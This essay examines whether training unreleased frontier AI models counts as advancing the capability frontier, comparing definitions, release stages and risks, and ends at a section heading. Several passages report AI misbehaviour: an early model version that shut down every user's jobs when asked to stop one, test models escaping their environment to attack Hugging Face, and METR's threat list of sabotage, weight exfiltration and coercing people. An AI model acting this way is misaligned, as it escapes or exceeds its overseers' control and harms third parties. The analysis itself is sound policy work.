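# Whether training unreleased frontier AI models counts as advancing the capability frontier

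## What counts as a frontier model, and what "unreleased" means

The capability frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached. Companies advance it by training stronger models. They eventually release most of these models, but they keep some internal for months and may decide never to release others. People who work on AI safety and AI governance disagree about whether a model counts towards the frontier while its developer withholds it, for example when a company trains the strongest model in the world and tells nobody.

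A company that trains the best model yet but doesn't release it has advanced the frontier if "frontier" means the best model in existence, but not if it means the best model people can use, since nobody outside the company can do anything they couldn't do before.

The case is close to real events. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in a routine risk report that it had an internal model stronger than Claude Mythos 5, its best public model at the time. *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (Gizchina, 2026) recounted that the company called it "Model 2". Outsiders knew the model existed but could not use it. By November some employees of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI feared that their companies' unreleased models were too unsafe to release at all, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

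### How a model comes to exist

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called model weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides model development into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean a large body of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

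Post-training turns the base model into one people can use. The developer trains it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones (reinforcement learning). An output may count as good because human raters preferred it, or because a program could confirm it, as with a sum or a piece of code. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. They then build the model into a system with features such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful content. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models.

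Deployment means putting the system to use, either internally for the developer's own work or externally for private customers or the public. Release means giving other people access to the model, by letting them either download the weights or send requests to the company's servers. A stronger model can therefore exist that no outsider can use, from some point during training until its release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, follows one model through these stages. Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. Anthropic saved successive snapshots during training and kept a "helpful only" version without safeguards for some of its tests. With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot as soon as tests during training had shown it was ready. This time, Anthropic first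 limited access to a small group for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. On February 24, 2026, the company opened an early version to its staff. Six weeks later, on April 7, it published the system card and announced that it would not release the model to the general public, but that a limited set of partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic used its strongest model internally during those six weeks. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions, and changed the training several times in response. The version staff received in February therefore differed from the one partners received in April, which makes "finishes the strongest model in the world" a less definite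 event than it sounds. A release has a specific date, but capabilities emerge over a series of snapshots, and a developer may notice one well before calling the model done.

Six weeks is not a long wait by the standards of the field. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) collected the few cases on public record and found that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024.

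METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives a reason to think the end of training matters more than the day of release in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A company that has released a model through its own servers can end the risk from outside users by switching off access, and it can tell its staff to stop using the model. But once the weights exist, someone can steal them, even if the company stops further training. METR's point is about danger rather than the frontier, and the risk depends on weak security. Somebody who thinks that only release moves the frontier can accept all of this and reply that securely stored weights have changed nothing yet. The argument does show that training a model has consequences of its own, whatever the company later decides about release.

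### Frontier models, benchmarks and distillation

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable models of its time. Writing rules about such models requires a more precise definition, and two recent definitions differ in approach.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a state law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition applies whether or not the model is released. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a large enough training run, before there is any model to release.

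The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by contrast, defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold for computing power or model size. Under this definition, the boundary moves as the technology improves. It also depends on the tools and permissions people give a model, so the same weights may be at the frontier in one setting and behind it in another.

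Neither definition excludes a secret model, but applying them requires different information. A developer's own records show how much computing power it used, but that figure does not settle whether the frontier has moved, because a company can use 10^26 operations to train a model that is worse than its rivals'. A definition by capability addresses that question directly, but applying it requires someone who can compare the model with others.

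People usually compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. GPQA, for example, contains graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified contains programming problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that benchmarks are imperfect, partly because the test questions sometimes appear in models' training data and partly because high scores do not always carry over to real work. Outsiders can also run benchmarks on an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model that the public could not use solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. People could compare it with other models on those six problems but on very little else.

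Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). It can be cheap; some researchers have obtained highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Bengio and colleagues conclude that distillation cannot directly raise the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher, but that it can spread advanced abilities quickly, even from models whose weights are private.

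Releasing a model lets rivals send it questions and train on its answers, which they can't do while it is withheld. The developer, however, can distil an unreleased model into a smaller one and sell that. A withheld model may therefore improve public models without anyone outside the company knowing where the improvement came from.

### Unreleased models and internally deployed models

An unreleased model is a trained model that the general public cannot use. An internally deployed model is one that its developer uses for its own work. Some models fit both definitions and others fit only one, but writers often treat the two as the same thing. There is a small dispute in the literature about how to separate them.

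Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They based this on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which describes internal deployment as being "for use by the system's developer". They added the word "exclusively", which means that every internally deployed system is unreleased under their definition.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) reject the word "unreleased" in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They define internally deployed models by the work the models do, which they call privileged tasks: AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the systems the company uses to build and run its AI. They argue that most worries about internal use don't depend on who else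 has the model. For example, if a model writes the code that trains its successor, how closely people check that code matters just as much when the model is also on sale.

OpenAI's Astra model is a good test of the two definitions. In a September 2026 post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" during the time when it was not generally available. Astra was then both unreleased and doing privileged work, so it met both definitions. If OpenAI's engineers kept using it the day after its release, as they presumably did, their work and its risks were the same as before. The internal deployment had ended by the definition of Stix and colleagues but continued by that of Charnock and colleagues, which seems the more sensible description of what was happening inside the company.

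Mythos Preview is the opposite case. During its 24-hour review it was fully unreleased, but Anthropic kept it out of the tools staff would use to put it to work. It was tested for safety and performed no privileged tasks. A model that a company trains and then shelves would remain in that state permanently.

The stricter wording has some merit. Stix and colleagues write about AI *systems*, by which they mean the weights together with things like prompts and connected databases. A company may sell access to a model and also run the same weights internally with fewer safeguards and more permissions. The internal version is arguably a separate system that only the company can use, so it would meet their definition. The objection of Charnock and colleagues is strongest when staff and customers use the same system.

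Charnock and colleagues reserve the term "unreleased models" for models that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can use. They see a distinct danger in these models because outsiders find it hard to judge how capable they are, and so cannot judge how much harm a thief could do with one. The everyday sense of "unreleased" is a little wider and covers any model the public cannot use. Mythos Preview was still unreleased in that sense after April 7, although a number of partner organisations could use it by then.

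The California Legislature's bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but excludes providing it mainly for development or evaluation. The phrase "internal deployment" therefore contradicts the bill's definition, and the bill uses the term "internal use" instead.

Unreleased models don't appear in public comparisons, which affects how the frontier is measured. Deploying a model internally can affect how fast the frontier moves next, because a model that does research can help build a better one. A shelved model doesn't have this effect, even if it is the strongest in the world.

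### Why the wording matters

Some developers who worry about the dangers of AI, and some of their supporters, have held that a company should build strong models only if it does not push the frontier. In their view, a safety-minded company needs capable models to study but should not hurry the field towards more dangerous ones. The best-known example is a promise many people attributed to Anthropic. Whether a company has met this condition depends on what "the frontier" means.

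Anthropic's early history shows how different definitions of the frontier can give different answers. An employee later told a journalist, in a remark cited by Stix and colleagues, that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT" in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. If only release moves the frontier, Anthropic did not advance it during those six months, because it kept the model private. If existence is enough, the answer depends on whether another company had a better model at the time, which is hard to establish because the other companies did not publish lists of their models.

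The gap would be wider still for a company that planned to release nothing until the end. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Stix and colleagues infer that it will very probably keep every earlier model to itself. Such a company could overtake all its rivals and stay ahead for years. During that time, every model that beat the previous best would advance the frontier by the standard of existence, but none would by the standard of release.

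## Two definitions of the frontier: the best model that exists and the best model released

Both frontiers can be defined exactly if every model m has a single capability score c(m), which is higher for more capable models. The existing frontier at time t is the highest score among models that anyone has trained by then. The released frontier is the highest score among models that the general public can use at that time.

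E(t) = max { c(m) : someone has trained m by time t }

R(t) = max { c(m) : the general public can use m at time t }

The internal-public gap is the difference between the two:

G(t) = E(t) − R(t)

The gap between the best model that exists and the best model released is never negative, because the public can only use models that exist. It is zero when the public can use the best model. People also measure the gap in months, as the time since a model first surpassed the current best public model.

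Releasing a model cannot advance the existing frontier, because the model existed before its release. A limited release to selected partners moves neither frontier. The released frontier can fall if a company withdraws its best model, but the existing frontier, as defined here, cannot fall even if the developer deletes the model's weights.

Organisations in the field use both definitions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, covers any agent that substantially increases "the capability frontier", including agents that OpenAI deploys only internally. This must mean the frontier of existing models, because an internal agent cannot raise the frontier of released ones. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund, instead compares models with the released frontier of a year ago. For membership purposes, its *Our mission* counts a model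 as frontier if it outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months". An unreleased model can qualify, and so can one well behind the best model on sale. The Forum chose this test so that a wider group of companies would qualify.

### Why a single score is a simplification

No single score fully describes a real model. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a combined score can hide a large lead in one subject. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while holding back the experimental model that had reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad. That month there was clearly a gap in mathematics between the best model that existed and the best model released, but there may have been none in other subjects. A fuller treatment would score each model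 on each skill and draw a separate frontier for every skill.

A model's score also depends on how people test it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that omits the test conditions is only a claim about one testing set-up. Models that fail a task with a bare prompt often succeed when testers give them tools and better instructions. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. The uncertainty is probably larger for unreleased models, because fewer people have tried to get the most out of them.

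### An example with two labs

This example uses two invented labs, A and B. In January the best model in the world scores 100 on some scale. Lab B made it, and the public can use it. In March Lab A finishes a model that scores 130 and tells nobody. In June Lab B finishes a model that scores 115 and releases it the same day. In August a false rumour spreads that Lab A has a model scoring 150. In October Lab A releases the model that scored 130.

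| Month | Event | Existing frontier | Released frontier | Gap | Best model that Lab B believes exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Lab B's model is on sale | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| March | Lab A secretly finishes a model | 130 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| June | Lab B releases a new model | 130 | 115 | 15 | 115 |
| August | A false rumour spreads about Lab A | 130 | 115 | 15 | 150 |
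| October | Lab A releases its model | 130 | 130 | 0 | 130 |

If the frontier is the best model in existence, Lab A raises it by 30 points in March and Lab B never advances it. If the frontier is the best released model, it doesn't move until June, when Lab B raises it by 15 points, and Lab A raises it by another 15 in October. In June, Lab B could announce in good faith that it has the most capable model in the world, but it would be wrong because Lab A's unreleased model is better.

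Waiting also shrinks Lab A's contribution to the released frontier. Its model was 30 points ahead of everything else in March but only 15 ahead in October. If Lab B had released a model scoring 135 in September, Lab A's release would have added nothing. A lab can train the best model every year without advancing the released frontier if it always releases after a competitor has released one at least as good.

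The gap in points and the gap in months can move in opposite directions. Between March and June, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15 but grows from zero months to three, because the existing frontier passed 115 in March. When progress speeds up, the gap in points can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. A three-month delay leaves the public 15 points behind if the best labs gain five points a month, and 30 points behind if they gain ten.

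The last column shows a third quantity, the best model that a rival believes to exist. Each rival has its own estimate, which may be too high or too low. In March the existing frontier rises by 30 points, but Lab B's estimate doesn't change. In August a false rumour raises Lab B's estimate by 35 points, while both frontiers stay the same. Lab B might respond by buying more chips or cutting its safety tests short, and it would do the same if the rumour were true. In the table, Lab B drops the rumour after the October release, but it could instead conclude that Lab A is still hiding something better.

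### Which risks depend on which quantity

People who worry about advancing the frontier mostly worry about what happens as a result, and different harms depend on different quantities.

| Risk | What it mainly depends on | Does an idle, secret model add to it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse by the public | Released frontier | No |
| Theft of weights | Existing frontier, and how well the developer guards it | Yes, unless security is very strong |
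| Misuse by insiders | Existing frontier, and the gap | A little, since an insider could start it up |
| Harm from a misaligned model at work inside the lab | Existing frontier, if the lab runs the model | No, once nobody runs it |
| Faster AI research | Existing frontier, if the lab uses the model for research | No, apart from what staff learned by training it |
| Pressure on rivals | What rivals believe exists | No, while it stays secret |

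A criminal without inside access can use only public models. In the example, such a person gains nothing in March and gets a better tool in June and again in October. How much harm follows also depends on what defenders have. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of release decisions, compares giving a new AI model to everyone at once with giving it to defenders first. When both sides get it together, defenders can fix software faster, but attackers are also ready sooner, and the AI model does not change how quickly the fixes spread to users. Giving defenders a head start raised their calculated welfare score from −13.22 to −9.47 and cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. These numbers come from a calibrated model, not from observed attacks, but the mechanism is plausible. It means that the gap between the two frontiers can matter separately from how advanced either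 one is.

Theft is different because a thief can copy a model's weights whether or not the model is on sale. AI Frontiers argues that a foreign competitor that wants to lead rather than follow has to steal an internal model, since a public one is already months old. AI companies have failed to protect internal material before. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and in July 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Strictly, the risk depends on the best model a thief can reach, so a poorly guarded 115 at Lab B may be in more danger than a well-guarded 130 at Lab A. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection. In the example, the false August rumour could lead thieves to Lab A, where they would find its real unreleased model.

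Insiders can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it. METR suggests that employees might do so for ideological or practical reasons, and Stix and colleagues worry that a company could accumulate power without outsiders detecting it. The gap between the best existing model and the best released model matters for both concerns. An insider with a model scoring 130 has a large advantage if the public's best model scores 100, but none if the public also has a model scoring 130. Releasing the model therefore reduces the danger from insiders but increases the danger of misuse by the public.

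A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, can do damage while working inside the lab. METR lists sabotaging research, copying its own weights to outside computers, and persuading or coercing people into helping it, and notes that some of this could begin during training. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the test involved an unreleased model. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The risks also depend on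 access, since a weaker model that can edit the whole company's code may be more dangerous than a stronger one in a sealed environment.

How much AI speeds up a lab's research depends on the best model the lab uses for it. The effect already seems large at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was doing AI research.

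Pressure on rivals depends on what they believe, and news that isn't about a model can change those beliefs. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company could start a race just by disclosing that it had shifted a lot of computing power to internal research. Evidence that something is possible may also be enough to make other labs attempt it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls this a "four minute mile" effect.

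OpenAI's framework ties its safeguards to similar stages. For a model with "High" ability in cybersecurity, the company requires security controls during development, safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, and safeguards against misuse for external release. For the more dangerous "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model. No single event, whether finishing the model or releasing it, triggers all of these requirements.

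### The case for the released frontier

The main advantage of the released frontier is that people can observe it. Anyone can note the date of a release and run the same benchmarks on each public model, but nobody outside Lab A could have filled in the March row of the table. Even after giving METR a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. A promise that nobody can check is hard to enforce, because a company accused of breaking it can deny that it has the model.

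This is a good reason to measure the released frontier, but a weaker reason to say that no other frontier exists. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. Anyone who plotted progress from public releases would have dated the advance ten months late, because the model was already much better than its predecessors in some areas before its release.

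Outsiders can also partly observe the existing frontier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outside assessors access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a schedule that did not depend on releases. Participation was voluntary, and a company could drop out without the public learning of it. The released frontier always gives outsiders a lower bound as well, since the best existing model is at least as capable as the best released one.

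Another argument for the released definition is that an unused model does very little, which is correct for most of the risks in the table. But unreleased models are often in use, as Mythos Preview and Astra were. If what matters is whether a model does anything, it makes more sense to count it from the day someone starts using it, and a company's own engineers can start well before release. Lab A would then advance the frontier as soon as its staff began working with the 130 model, perhaps still in March.

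### The case for the existing frontier

METR argued in January 2025 that a powerful model can endanger the public while its developer merely possesses it or uses it internally, through theft, insider misuse or the model's own unintended goals. This is the best-known argument for examining models before release. Many AI companies' safety policies concentrated on tests before public deployment, much as carmakers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger is to the people who will ride in them. METR objects that a test shortly before release comes too late to prevent harms that occur before then.

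The same article compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before deployment. METR wants the same for models that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. It recommends that companies forecast a model's capabilities before training it, test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, and secure their existing models' weights before developing stronger models. It also wants them to publish how they make these decisions and to protect whistleblowers better.

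METR argues that if developers hide a capability, the public cannot prepare for it or have a say in it. This part of the argument would hold even if no accident ever happened. For example, image generators without safeguards can produce extremely realistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know this have less reason to distrust a suspicious photograph, so anyone who has such a generator can fool them.

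This is a convincing argument about danger, and the attack on Hugging Face has since provided a real example. But it does not quite establish that the existing frontier is the thing to watch. Every powerful model carries these dangers, while only the best model sets the frontier, so training the second-best model in the world can raise the risk without advancing any frontier. Suppose Lab B had secretly trained a model scoring 125 in April. The existing frontier would not have moved, because Lab A already had a model scoring 130, but thieves would have had a second target and Lab B's staff would have had a stronger tool.

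A better reason to care about the maximum is that internal models shape later public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment. When a company uses its best systems to speed up research and improve training, its private choices affect how fast public systems improve and in what direction. Distillation is a more direct route. If Lab A had distilled its secret model into one scoring 120 and released it in July, the released frontier would have risen by five points. Under the released definition, Lab A's advance would date from July, even though the model that made it possible existed in March.

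The best released model would become a worse guide to the best model that exists if companies held more back. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public deployment. One participant predicted that labs would withhold their largest models, partly for fear that others would distil them, and sell cheaper models distilled from them. Others pointed to commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting, which make prolonged secrecy less likely. Twenty answers are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that researchers take the possibility seriously.

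### A model that nobody uses or hears about

Suppose, finally, that Lab A finishes its model in March, locks the weights away offline and never runs the model again, and that no outsider hears of it. The existing frontier has risen from 100 to 130, but perhaps nothing else has changed.

Training a model usually changes something even if the lab doesn't release it. Someone could steal the weights. If Lab A changed its mind or got a new owner, it could put its 130 model to work within days instead of after months of training. The people who trained the model also know that their method works, and they can use that knowledge in the next training run or take it to another company. Deleting the weights would prevent theft and quick use, but the staff would keep the knowledge.

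An unreleased model would change nothing only if its security were perfect, the lab never reversed its decision to withhold it, and the staff learned nothing useful from training it. The last condition is the hardest to believe, because developers learn from large training runs even when the resulting model disappoints them. If all three conditions held, someone who defines the frontier as the best model that exists would still have to call the model an advance, but someone who cares about the frontier because of its dangers would have no reason to mind.

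## The stages between a secret model and a public one

Unlike the model in that example, most unreleased models move gradually towards some kind of release, and more people get to use them or hear about them along the way. In March 2023, commenters on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, ranked some of these steps. They were responding to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on why a company that worries about AI would build it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, had posted it there as *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*.

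### The 2023 ranking

Some commenters gave Anthropic credit for not releasing its model Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Another doubted that this had slowed anyone down, since word of Claude might have reached OpenAI anyway. One commenter replied that Anthropic could have shown restraint and still put pressure on OpenAI, and ranked five courses of action by how much they speed up AI development, from least to most:

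1. building nothing
2. building a model and keeping it completely secret
3. building a model that competitors learn about
4. building a model and creating public hype with demonstrations
5. building a model, creating hype and releasing it to users and customers

Another commenter welcomed these distinctions but added that an action can be very bad even if there are worse ones. This person did not want to excuse a company for an action that would look blameworthy on its own just because the company had not done the worst or second-worst thing. The commenter had not yet decided whether Anthropic's own release policy was good or bad.

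The reply matters because a ranking gives the order of the steps but not their sizes. If building a secret model brings dangerous AI forward by a year and each later step brings it forward by another week, withholding the model prevents very little of the acceleration. If building the model brings dangerous AI forward by only a week and releasing it adds a year, withholding it prevents nearly all of the acceleration. Both cases fit the ranking, so people who accept the same order can still disagree about whether training an unreleased model is acceptable, because they disagree about how much building one in secret speeds up dangerous AI.

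Complete secrecy is also hard to achieve. The forum post *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative* points out that a company can do its research internally, never sell a product, and still spread what it learns when employees talk at parties or take jobs elsewhere. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which considers whether a company could secretly use AI to build far stronger AI within months, adds that leaks become more likely as the project grows and more people know about it, that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and that the computers and their energy supply are hard to hide. These leaks differ in what they reveal, and a satellite photograph of a data centre shows only that a company can train a large model, not how good its models are.

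### Earlier scales of release

AI companies were already releasing models in stages before the debate about unreleased ones. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019, but at first published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million weights. It published the 355 million version in May, then the 774 million version, and finally the full 1.5 billion version nine months after the announcement.

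In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it had worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI released the larger versions after finding minimal evidence of misuse, and said that beneficial uses of the model and work with outside partners had also made it more confident about releasing them.

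GPT-2's staged release delayed use of the full model more than knowledge of it. In February, OpenAI announced the largest version, which already existed, and published samples of its writing, so competitors knew roughly what a model of that size could do months before they could download it. On the LessWrong ranking, the full model spent those months at the fourth step.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, turned practices like this into a general scale with six levels:

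- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the system.
- **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases it in steps, as with GPT-2.
- **Hosted:** people use it on the developer's servers through a simple interface, as with ChatGPT.
- **Cloud-based or API:** outside programs can send it requests, and sometimes customers can fine-tune it.
- **Downloadable:** people can copy the weights.
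- **Fully open:** the developer publishes everything, including the training data.

The second level, unlike the others, is a schedule for moving between levels. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 might now count as downloadable. The schedule can fail, as it did for Stability AI, which first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

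Solaiman designed the gradient to show a trade-off between openness and control. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study and concentrate less power in large companies, but their misuse is harder to prevent. A system's position on the gradient does not necessarily indicate how much it accelerates the field.

The GPT-2 stages and the gradient are also based on what outsiders can use, and neither helps much in describing what happens inside a company. OpenAI's first stage began the day it announced GPT-2. Solaiman based the gradient on systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022, which excludes any they kept secret. The description of the fully closed level does mention systems unknown even to most of the developer's own staff, but its examples are Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher, which the companies had announced. The level covers both well-known models and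 ones the public has never heard of, and it doesn't distinguish an unused model from one that writes its developer's code.

### Eight stages

A scale for unreleased models needs separate stages at the closed end as well as the open end. The table below has eight, ordered roughly by how many people can use the model, and assumes that the model is better than every earlier one.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What rivals can learn | Which frontier moves |
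| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained but idle | Nobody, though some staff could start it up | Nothing about the model unless someone talks | Existing |
| Safety testing only | A small team of testers | Nothing, unless the developer publishes results or someone talks | Neither |
| Use by staff | Employees | Rumours, which become likelier as more staff use it | Neither |
| Use for AI research | Employees, and AI agents working for them | Little directly, though the developer's next models may arrive sooner | Neither at once; the existing frontier later, if the work produces a better model |
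| Access for outside testers or government | Selected evaluators and officials | Whatever the testers or the developer publish | Neither |
| Limited release to partners | Chosen organisations | That it exists, and roughly what it can do | Neither |
| Paid public access | Anyone who pays | How it does on any test they care to run, plus outputs for distillation | Released |
| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware to run it | The weights and the model's structure, but not necessarily how the developer trained it | Neither, if the public could already use it; otherwise released |

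Neither frontier moves between the first stage and the seventh unless the model is used to help build a better one. During that time, however, a model can go from being stored on a disk to being used by dozens of companies. Claude Mythos was between the first and seventh stages in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had finished training it and was testing it with a small group of early-access customers.

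Use by staff and use for AI research look the same from outside and may involve the same employees, but they differ in what the model is allowed to do. An employee can ask a model to summarise a meeting without giving it any special permissions. A model that does AI research may be able to edit experimental code and launch training runs, two of the permissions that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes. If customers made a similar change in how they used a released model, people would notice it through user reports, press coverage and outside research. Internal models produce none of these signals. They also have no customers who need a stable version, so the company can keep fine-tuning them, and a model may have changed a good deal by the time anyone outside sees it.

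At the fifth stage, what the public and rivals learn depends on how freely testers can report what they find. A tester who relies on the developer for access may hesitate to publish an unflattering result. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors don't have to worry about losing access.

Solaiman points out that people with access to a limited release can share their screens or passwords with people who have none, and that the developer cannot fully monitor this. The restriction still makes sharing harder. If the developer has given partners the weights, one of them can pass on the whole model.

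Public access lets rivals test a model, but it does not show them how to build it. They can sometimes work out technical details. For example, researchers used a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI to determine the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the company's API. The post *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative* accepts that rivals might similarly infer some of the architecture of Anthropic's Claude 3, but predicts that they would not discover anything that made the model good.

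Rivals can do much more with a model once its developer publishes the weights. They can study it directly, fine-tune it and remove its safety filters. Most individuals gain less from this because ordinary computers cannot run a large model, as Solaiman observes. A competing lab has the hardware, so this last stage may help the developer's rivals more than it helps the public.

Models can skip stages or go through them in a different order. A company can publish the weights on the day it finishes training, or let a government test a model before its own staff start using it. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of the most advanced systems to be used only inside the companies that made them, possibly for as long as they are in service. For a model that is never released, use for AI research would be the final stage.

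### When an earlier step speeds up the field more

The LessWrong ranking is plausible when it compares different ways of handling the same model. A company that releases its model can keep using it internally, so it keeps whatever it gained from the earlier steps. Release also brings in revenue, gives rivals something to test and copy, and may help the company train its next model. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers the objection that developers might need to learn from many customers' interactions to train powerful models, in which case a company that kept its models secret would slow itself down.

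The ranking is less reliable for comparing different models, because a strong model at an early step can matter more than a weak one at a late step. Suppose Lab A is responsible for a quarter of the field's progress, and secretly uses a strong model to double the pace of its own research. The field then moves 25% faster (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.25). If Lab B quietly releases a model slightly better than the best public one, and this makes everybody's research 1% faster, Lab A's secret model has still sped up the field 25 times as much.

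The quarter and the 1% are invented, but the doubling is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026. In 2023 a commenter could reasonably treat a secret model as having little effect, because models did not yet help much with AI research.

Lab A's private work is part of the field's progress if the worry is how soon anyone will build a dangerous model. At first, the public and other labs would see little sign that Lab A had sped up anyone but itself, because its discoveries stay inside the company until it releases something built with them or its researchers take them elsewhere.

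The effect of a public release also depends on how far the model is ahead of what people can already use. According to the forum post, Claude 3 gave OpenAI little reason to make drastic changes because it was not very far ahead. If Anthropic had released a model as good as the one OpenAI would have ready by January 2025, OpenAI might have rethought its plans. Both would be public releases at the same step of the ranking, but the stronger model would put much more pressure on a competitor.

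A technical paper can make a closed model more useful to rivals than a public model of similar strength. Solaiman separates access to a model from the materials that help others replicate it, such as the training code, the configuration settings and a paper describing the training process. A developer can publish these without letting anyone use the model. DeepMind described Gopher in a detailed paper but kept the model closed. A rival building something similar may learn more from such a paper than from months of querying a public model whose developer explains nothing.

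Hype and release can also happen separately or in a different order. The ranking places hype from demonstrations before release, but a commenter in the *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* discussion attributed the huge wave of excitement around ChatGPT to its public release. A company can also put a model on sale with hardly any publicity, or give an impressive demonstration of one that nobody else can use. If competitors react mainly to what they think they have to beat, the demonstration could speed them up more than the quiet sale.

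The eight stages have a similar exception because they are ordered by who has access to the model, not by how much each stage speeds up AI development. Government testing comes after use for AI research because the testers are outsiders. But a few weeks of government testing would probably speed up AI development much less than the developer's own staff would by using the model for research over the same weeks.

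## What Anthropic was understood to have promised about unreleased models

In March 2024, Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models and described the strongest as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Some people on LessWrong felt misled, because they had long believed that Anthropic would not push the frontier. Others replied that the company had never promised this. Much of the argument concerned what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told people in private. The remarks those people recalled limited what Anthropic could release, but not what it could train.

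### Two reports of private conversations

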